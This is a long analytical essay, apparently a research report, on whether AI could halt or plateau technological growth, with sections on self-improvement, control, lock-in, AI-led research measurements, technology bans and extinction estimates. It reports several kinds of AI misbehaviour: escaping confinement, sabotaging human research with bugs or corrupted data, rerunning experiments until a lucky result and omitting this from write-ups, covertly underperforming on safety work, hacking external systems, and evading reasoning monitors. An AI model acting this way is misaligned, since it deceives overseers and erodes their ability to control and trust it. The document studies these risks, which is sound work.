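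People could lose control to AI without noticing when, even if they keep a formal right of approval. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines an AI that needs human permission for each step in improving itself. At some point people may no longer understand the steps, yet allow them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail when a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to reject a superhuman system's advice about its successor.

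### Good and Vinge expected acceleration

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good expected such a machine before 2000.

Chalmers describes a related argument about speed. If computer speed doubles after every two years of design work and computers take over that work, the designers think twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so speed grows hyperbolically and would become infinite in four years if physical limits did not stop it.

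In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by runaway change that nobody could control. He thought a ban would fail even if every government feared the result, because any country or company that broke it would gain so much. He also doubted that people could keep such a machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, each minute would give it the equivalent of almost two years to plan an escape. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

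In Vinge's alternative future, machines never reach human intelligence and progress ends. Computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate its design, and people live in a golden age much like the one Stent predicted. Vinge notes that Stent named intelligence beyond the human level as something that would overturn his forecast. Both therefore saw advanced AI as a way to avoid a plateau, while later writers suggested that it could cause one.

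### A controller built to hold technology back

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed deliberately building an AI to slow technological progress. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would not rapidly increase its own intelligence. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel hoped that people would know by then what kind of successor they wanted.

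Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that prevents the singularity permanently. It presents the nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters could arise.

Even the strict version would let most technology keep advancing while AI leveled off. Goertzel's nanny also has to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which would take major advances in medicine, farming and robotics. If the rest of the economy kept growing 2% a year, its output would rise about 52-fold during the nanny's 200 years.

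Two of the nanny's instructions also conflict. It must stop people from building anything that threatens its control, but it must eventually give that control to a more intelligent successor. Somebody has to develop this successor while the nanny is still in charge, so if the nanny judged every candidate dangerous, the delay could become permanent. Goertzel tells the nanny to be open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals, but admits that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

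Building a safe nanny is also a problem. In an objection described in the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that it would mean solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, there is less reason to build the nanny first. Goertzel replies that preserving a system's goals is far harder while it redesigns itself than while it stays much the same. A nanny that stays much the same avoids that difficulty, but its original goals still have to be right.

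Protecting people from dangerous inventions can also require new inventions. An AI nanny trying to stop engineered diseases would need better vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks. It would probably ban some lines of research and speed up others, so it could either slow or speed up technological progress overall.

A controller might also slow technology to preserve a stable order. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A superintelligent machine could be that agency, but so could a world democracy or a dictatorship, in which case people would still make the decisions.

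A singleton could end races that push technology forward, including arms races and a rush to claim resources in space. It could also stagnate without any rival to overtake it. When one country falls behind today, its people can emigrate, copy their neighbours or lose a war to them. Suppose each of ten independent countries has a 50% chance of stagnating for a century. The chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand, whereas for a single world authority it is one in two. (Real countries influence each other, so the true gap would be smaller.)

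However, Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid or unimaginative. Some might encourage variety, or let different societies develop in their own ways. A singleton also depends on technology, especially surveillance, for its security, and it has to consider the risk from asteroids and possibly from other civilisations. A single decision-maker could halt progress worldwide, but it wouldn't necessarily want to.

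### Why an AI might refuse to build a better one

An AI might hold back for its own sake. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the usual reason to fear advanced AI, which is that a very capable system with different goals could harm people to achieve them. An AI considering whether to build a more capable successor faces the same danger. (By an AI's fears or wants, Salib means only that it would act as if it had them.)

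An AI may not benefit from copying its goal into its successor. Suppose the AI's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible itself. A successor with the same goal would also try to make the paper clips itself, so the two would compete for metal, and the more capable one would win.

The successor could also learn something different from the same training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. It had learned to value keys, although the researchers had rewarded it only for opening chests.

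An AI rewarded for making paper clips might learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting was faster and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original AI would consider the result a failure. To pass on its own values, the original AI would first have to find them among the billions of numbers in its network, a problem that people have not solved either.

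Salib expects AI systems to be able to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align a successor, which means ensuring that it shares their goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

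According to Salib, GPT-4 could already explain his argument in 2024. Progress has continued since then. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and that none of the abilities it can measure has levelled off. This shows that an AI's understanding of the argument isn't enough to stop progress, but it doesn't refute Salib, because people still decide to build each new model.

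An AI could also become more capable with less risk to its goals by running on faster chips or in more copies. Salib replies that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, and that many copies together might behave in ways none of them intended. Building a chip factory would also be slow and hard to hide. These are reasons for an AI to be careful, but they don't show that the danger would outweigh the benefit.

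Even if Salib is right, the plateau would last only until an AI learned to align its successor, and AIs would have a strong motive to solve that problem. If the work took 30 years, a forecaster could easily mistake the plateau for the end of growth. The plateau would also affect only AI itself. AI systems with human-level ability could still design better batteries and medicines, and because companies could run many of them, research in those fields might go faster than it does now.

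### When a successor is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows when an AI in control should take the risk. Let $v$ be the share of its goals that it can achieve without a successor. A successor would achieve everything, but with probability $p$ it would have different goals, and the original AI would get nothing. Building it is worthwhile if

$$1 - p > v.$$

An AI that can achieve half of what it wants should accept a risk of up to 50% when building a successor, while one that can achieve 99% should accept no more than 1%. A nearly satisfied AI would therefore be very cautious, even though it still had something to gain. Similarly, in Jones's analysis, people with bounded utility would stop the dangerous AI sooner.

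Complete satisfaction would remove the motive for further progress, but it may be rare. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the "instrumental convergence thesis" that AI systems are likely to seek resources, self-preservation and self-improvement because these help with almost any goal. The web page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* similarly argues that being smarter would probably help someone get whatever they want.

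Even a modest goal can be difficult to complete with certainty. Salib gives the example of an AI whose only task is to dust one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to check repeatedly for missed specks. If each tenfold increase in checking cut the chance of an error to a tenth, the AI would go from 99% certainty to 99.9% and then 99.99%, but never reach 100%. It would stop only if its goal also took into account the resources that checking used, or if it treated some level of certainty as good enough. Designers could try to give it such a limit, but training might not produce the one they intended.

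A rival makes waiting riskier. Let $q$ be the chance that a rival overtakes the AI if it waits, leaving it with nothing, and suppose that building a successor would remove this threat. The AI should then accept any risk below

$$1 - (1-q)v.$$

The table gives the highest risk of different goals that it should accept.

| Share of goals it can achieve alone | No rival | 10% chance that a rival overtakes it | 50% chance that a rival overtakes it |
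|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 99% | 1% | 11% | 51% |

A serious rival makes the most satisfied AI about 50 times more willing to take the risk, because that AI has the most to lose by waiting. Satisfaction therefore does little to slow progress unless one system is firmly in charge.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the reasons an AI might seek power with those neorealism gives for states. In that theory of international relations, states seek power because nobody above them guarantees their safety. Goertzel defends his AI nanny on similar grounds, arguing that an AI with no equals would not face the competition that makes others seek power. Even without rivals to fear, though, such an AI could still find resources useful for its other goals.

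Rivals could also agree to stop. At an October 2026 meeting that Conitzer attended, some people described the choice to start recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Others disagreed. Salib suggests it may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer to stop if it could be sure the other would too. That would make an agreement easier, but each side would still need to trust the other.

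Salib thinks AI systems might manage this better than people, because they could show each other their code and there would be very few of them at first. But companies could keep building new systems that had not joined the agreement. To prevent this, the existing systems might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. From outside, the sabotage could look like a shortage of ideas, because researchers would work as hard as before but discover less.

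### Lock-in and how long a halt could last

A halt would end growth for good only if nothing later restarted it. Lock-in, a state in which an institution or set of goals becomes stable for a very long time, could prevent a restart. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to stay in power.

Human institutions rarely last that long. An institution with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, its chance of collapsing each year would have to be about 0.00007%.

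Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI could make such stability possible. Human rulers die, and their successors interpret their wishes differently. An AI system's goals are digital, so an institution could store many copies, compare them and correct any errors. It could also restore an earlier version of a system whose goals had drifted, and keep its machines far enough apart for some to survive any local disaster. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

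In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes other ways the future could become fixed. If people stopped ageing, for example, a ruler might never have to give up power. New technology has often upset political orders, and this source of change would disappear once people or machines had invented nearly everything possible. The end of technological growth could therefore cause lock-in, as well as result from it.

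The evidence for lock-in is mostly theoretical, since nobody has built an institution like this. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Even an institution that copies its goals accurately might apply them differently in situations its founders never imagined.

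Lock-in preserves goals, so its effect on technology depends on those goals. An institution that wanted to keep every village as it was in 2100 would try to stop most invention for as long as the institution lasted. One that wanted to settle as many planets as possible would push technology towards its physical limits. People could not change course in either case, but only the first would cause technology to plateau early.

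### People could lose influence while growth continues

People could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people have less power to demand anything in return.

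Each step toward AI control could seem sensible. A company that replaces its managers with AI makes more profit, and a government that does the same makes faster decisions. Competitors then have to follow. A state that gets most of its taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and they find it harder to pass laws that would restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this loss of influence could be permanent even if no AI system planned it.

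There is little reason to expect AI control to slow technological growth, because companies and states hand decisions to AI in order to grow faster or become stronger. But the benefits might stop reaching people. Suppose people consume all of the world's output at first, and output then grows 10% a year while the amount they consume, including medicine, housing and travel, stays constant. After 50 years, output is 117 times as high and people consume less than 1% of it. The rest goes into more machines and whatever those machines do.

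The same split could occur in a much more benign future. De Grey imagines friendly computers that fade into the background of human life. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton could be almost undetectable from day to day, and Vinge imagines unaltered humans who only appear to be masters. People in such a world might be satisfied and believe they had chosen to stop inventing. They would find out whether they were still in control only if they changed their minds and tried to start again.

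Human life could also change more slowly than the machines' own technology even while people are still in charge. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence cannot shorten the wait to see what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen earlier than a constitution allows. It expects delays like these to keep setting the pace of change that most people notice. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting everything machines can do or only what reaches people.

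People might not be able to follow the machines' part in this growth. In the most extreme outcome that Conitzer considers, AI understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp. Even if the AI sincerely wanted their opinion on its plans, they could not give a useful one, just as a dog can't usefully advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. People might still be able to make simpler choices, as a dog can choose whether to have dinner before going to the park.

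## Measuring how far AI already directs research

By late 2026, AI systems did a large share of the research at the companies that build them, but they chose only small parts of it, and people could still overrule them. Most published measurements cover how much of the research AI does, rather than how much it chooses or whether people can overrule it. Nearly all of them depend on data from the companies. They also cover only research on AI, which may be easier to automate than research on drugs or batteries because most of it happens on computers.

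### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale like the one from the research group Epoch AI, which rates research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which counts as leading, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. At level 5, AI would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of Anthropic's work had reached level 3 or 4, and none had reached level 5.

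The share of work done by AI doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. With 90% done instantly, it would go ten times as fast. Anthropic's own models also did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured the pace more directly by having staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interview about fifteen people and study internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

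The table compares this work with two other measurements of speed.

| What was measured | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | the rate before October 2025 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | the rate before October 2025 |
| People using Claude Fable 5 on one programming task | 1.8 | people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 |
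| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | 12 | working without AI |

The last figure comes from interviews and informal polls of people using Anthropic's best unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a twelvefold gain could also be real and still only double the company's pace if it applied to about 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before. Jones and Tonetti's weak links would limit a whole economy in the same way.

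The 1.4 figure is harder to explain away. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

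Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

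The programming figure in the table comes from a small randomised experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Random assignment avoids relying on people to judge their own productivity, but the experiment covers only one task, and its measure of success is obvious, as it is in the tasks AI does best.

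OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. In the November edition of *Research acceleration*, the company estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

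AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method. The testers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

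Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. A person would therefore have to check every result, which uses up some of the time AI saves. Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training but still did not match it, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too.

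These results are compatible with METR's, because a company can double its pace by giving good assistants to good researchers, even if the assistants would achieve little alone. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When OpenAI set that threshold in 2025, reaching it meant roughly that the model helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Such an engineer does a lot of work but does not decide what the company studies.

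### What AI chooses

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports what OpenAI's researchers said about the ideas behind the company's latest models. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Researchers who work on the first stage said they had developed some with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

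Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of choice by comparing the next step Claude proposed with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such steps, so an AI that chose them all would have considerable influence over a project. But in every case a person had already chosen the question, and the test used moments when people were likely to perform worst.

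Longer projects also require a willingness to abandon failing approaches. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of agents working on open-ended research questions. The agents made progress on the engineering but showed poor judgement and did not backtrack when an approach wasn't working. Reviewers rejected both resulting papers.

A system can also affect the direction of research without being asked to choose it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Suppose managers divide computing power equally between two projects, and the AI works well on one and badly on the other. The first will advance faster, and the managers may conclude that the second is a harder problem. Any consistent tendency of this kind would affect the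 pace of research, whether or not the AI intended it.

This kind of influence would do more to change which technologies advance than to slow technology as a whole. If AI did good research on making models more capable but poor safety research, the safeguards would arrive late while the models themselves arrived on time. AI systems could flatten technological growth overall only by holding back in most fields at once, and only if people could not detect this or could not replace them.

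### Whether people can still overrule it

People have stopped AI systems several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained to work on one problem for a long time, that took unwanted actions earlier tests had not caught. The company cut off access, added tests and monitoring, and then allowed limited use again. Shirin Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) that OpenAI also paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

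These pauses show that OpenAI could still stop its systems once it noticed a problem, but noticing problems increasingly depends on other automated systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor checked each action before it ran. According to Mint, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

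A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehavior. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. People could therefore lose control without noticing, as Conitzer warns.

They could also give up the decision deliberately, and AI leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Axios cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

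Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

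Amodei's distinction is close to the one between doing research and choosing it. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, still picks the destination. The distinction is less clear when the task is a series of choices, such as running a research programme for ten years. None of these leaders claimed that people could no longer overrule AI, so their dispute is evidence of what they say they would allow. They also run competing companies, and all want those companies to seem trustworthy.

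### When people have held technology back

While people remain in control, they can slow technology themselves. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had already argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call. But Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia thought companies could pace themselves safely, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In October, METR was still finding about twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, though a few weeks is too short to judge the call's effect.

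Biological weapons are the best-known case of a technology that governments agreed to give up. In 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme. A country with nuclear weapons had little military use for germs, and American research might have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

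The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it, later recalled that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The United States kept to the ban because its leaders thought they were giving up little, but Soviet leaders feared a rival and knew that nobody could check whether they complied.

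Geneticists managed a much shorter pause. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers everywhere apparently complied. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, and most experiments resumed. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funding, so a laboratory that ignored the pause would have been noticed and would have risked losing its funding. By 1978, scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

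Restraint over editing human embryos has lasted longer, despite one famous breach. Changes to an embryo's genes pass to its descendants, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and for years afterwards no other scientist announced such a birth.

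Most families lose little from this restraint. Parents who carry an inherited disease can usually have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Researchers could also edit patients' body cells, which does not affect descendants, and British regulators approved the first such treatment using the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2023. The restraint may not last, because American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

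None of these cases slowed biology as a whole. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Researchers who could not pursue one line of work moved to others, often with the same tools.

AI is harder to give up than germ weapons or edited embryos, because its developers expect enormous commercial and military gains and have no close substitute for it. But it is easier to control in one respect. As with genetics in 1974, only a few organisations can work at the frontier, and in AI they need data centres too large to hide easily. Inspectors could count chips more easily than find a better algorithm on a laptop, so an agreement might control the size of training runs for longer than it could control ideas.

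Stopping AI would also affect other fields more than the earlier bans did, since AI could do research in all of them. Medicine and energy research would again depend on the number of human researchers, which may fall as populations shrink.

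## Estimating the chance of extinction or unrecovered collapse

Extinction cannot be reversed, unlike a government ban on a technology. Because there are no past human extinctions to count, forecasters work from how long people have already survived, how earlier societies recovered from collapse, and what experts believe. Their estimates vary from about 0.01% a century to several per cent, partly because they cover different dangers.

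### Extinction, lasting collapse and recovery

Extinction reduces the technology in use to zero. In an unrecovered collapse, the level falls and stays low, while in a collapse with recovery it falls and then rises again. Suppose a disaster cuts output by 90%. If output then grows 2% a year, it returns to its old level in about 116 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the pace of farming societies, recovery takes about 2,300 years. A century after the disaster, output in the slow case would still be only 11% of its old level, and people alive then could easily conclude that it would never recover. A forecast of unrecovered collapse therefore needs to specify how long output must stay low before the collapse counts as unrecovered.

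*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Extinction is complete only when every human has died, so a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. Recovery means regaining the capacity for a viable civilisation, even if people don't rebuild today's institutions. The paper also lists permanent human disempowerment, which belongs under autonomous control, so a forecaster using a survey figure has to check whether it includes disempowerment.

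Extinction is much harder to cause than collapse. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A disaster that killed 99.99% of today's population would still leave about 830,000 people. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that evidence for a severe AI disaster is not yet evidence for extinction. Someone who predicts extinction also has to explain why the harm would spread everywhere, why nobody could stop it and why no group would survive and adapt.

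### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

For natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, the best evidence is that people are still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from a constant hazard rate $\mu$, the chance per year of extinction. The chance of surviving $t$ years is then

$$P = e^{-\mu t}.$$

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a 1 in 14,000 risk of extinction each year would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, and a species with a 1 in 87,000 risk would have a one-in-ten chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Dating the origin of humans earlier would lower both limits.

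| Start of the record | Length in years | Probable upper limit per year | Nearly certain upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limits in the top row come to about 0.1% and 0.7% over a century, but the true risk could be far lower. This method covers natural dangers nobody has thought of, which a list of asteroids and volcanoes would miss.

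Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck, since only people whose ancestors survived can look back and count the years. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that a new species must still take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone can study its past. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the few species that managed it would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, and their scientists would find a short history. Because human scientists find a long history, a high hazard rate is still unlikely. In this version, accounting for survivorship raises the nearly certain limit by a factor of only about 1.2, however slow the step is.

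The objection works if developing science takes a nearly fixed time. If every species needed about 200,000 years, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, however high the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible because the timing varied so much among humans. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but spread widely in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Evidence from other species also fits the limits on the extinction rate. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate from mammal fossils gives each species only about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year.

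None of this covers dangers that earlier people didn't face. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. For a record that short, the same formula gives a probable upper limit of 2.8% a year and a nearly certain upper limit of 17%, which are so high that they rule out almost no one's estimate. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If he was right, and only one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' illustrative figure), the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was at least 1 in 3,000.

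The natural limit still helps in estimating dangers that modern life makes worse. Someone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that air travel, crowded cities and other modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

### Gott's rule for the industrial age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that needs even less information. Suppose someone observes a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. There is a 95% chance that the moment falls after the first 2.5% of that lifetime and before the last 2.5%. At the early end of this range, one fortieth of the lifetime has passed and 39 fortieths remain. At the late end, the proportions are reversed. So, with 95% confidence,

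$$\frac{t_{\text{past}}}{39} < t_{\text{future}} < 39\,t_{\text{past}}.$$

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Naudé (2026) applies the rule to industrial growth, which he dates from 1700. By this rule, growth that has lasted 326 years should last between 8 and 12,714 more. The rule also gives a 23% chance that it ends within a century and an even chance that it lasts at least another 326 years.

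The rule's main weakness is its assumption that the present is a random moment, which discards everything else people know. Applied to a 60-year-old, the rule gives an even chance of living past 120, which records of human lifespans show is far too high. Forecasters have no such records for industrial civilisations, but they do know about nuclear arsenals, falling birth rates and AI, none of which the rule takes into account.

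The estimate also depends on whether the forecaster starts from the age of the species or the age of industrial growth. Gott used the species' age of 200,000 years and found that humanity might last up to another 7.8 million years. Naudé says this ignored the Industrial Revolution, which "severely constrains" how long humans will last. But a calculation based on the age of industrial growth estimates how long that growth will last. Growth could end in a few centuries because people are satisfied, while the species survives for millions of years.

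### Naudé's terminal phase

Besides Gott's rule, Naudé uses a count of births to argue that the Industrial Revolution began the last phase of human existence. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If a person alive today is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of all human births, there is an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will follow. At the current rate of 134 million a year, that many births would take about 873 years.

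This figure depends heavily on future birth rates. If the population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and then holds steady, Naudé finds that the date moves to about 5475. He also cites the physicist Ken Olum's objection that a person is more likely to exist at all if humanity has a long future with many people in it, which offsets the reason to expect a short one.

Part of the argument uses a model that the physicist Brandon Carter devised in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late on Earth. In the model, life must pass through $k$ improbable steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable. The chance of completing them all by time $t$ is proportional to $t^k$. On planets where life succeeds, the last step comes on average after a fraction $k/(k+1)$ of the available time, which is 86% for six steps.

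Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution also needed six steps: a large population, enough knowledge, smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. Because it began roughly 300,000 years into human history, he infers that humanity may be in the last 10% to 20% of its existence.

This inference requires a deadline, and Naudé doesn't have one. Carter could use the Sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Measured against that deadline, the Industrial Revolution came extremely early in human history. It looks late only if we already assume that humanity will end soon. Even if there were a suitable deadline and Naudé were right about the six steps, 300,000 years would be six-sevenths of a 350,000-year total, leaving 50,000 years, about four times his upper limit.

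The data don't support six steps either. When Naudé fits the power law to estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1700, he gets an exponent of 0.6. He then replaces the estimates with a curve built to have an exponent of six, so the new figures cannot be evidence for that exponent.

In any case, the exponent of such a fit does not count steps, because Carter's formula gives the probability of completing a sequence, not the size of an economy. The exponent also depends on the starting year. World output rose about 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1700. Counted from the origin of the species, time increased by only 0.6% over the same period, so the exponent would be about 220, which is an implausible number of steps for the Industrial Revolution.

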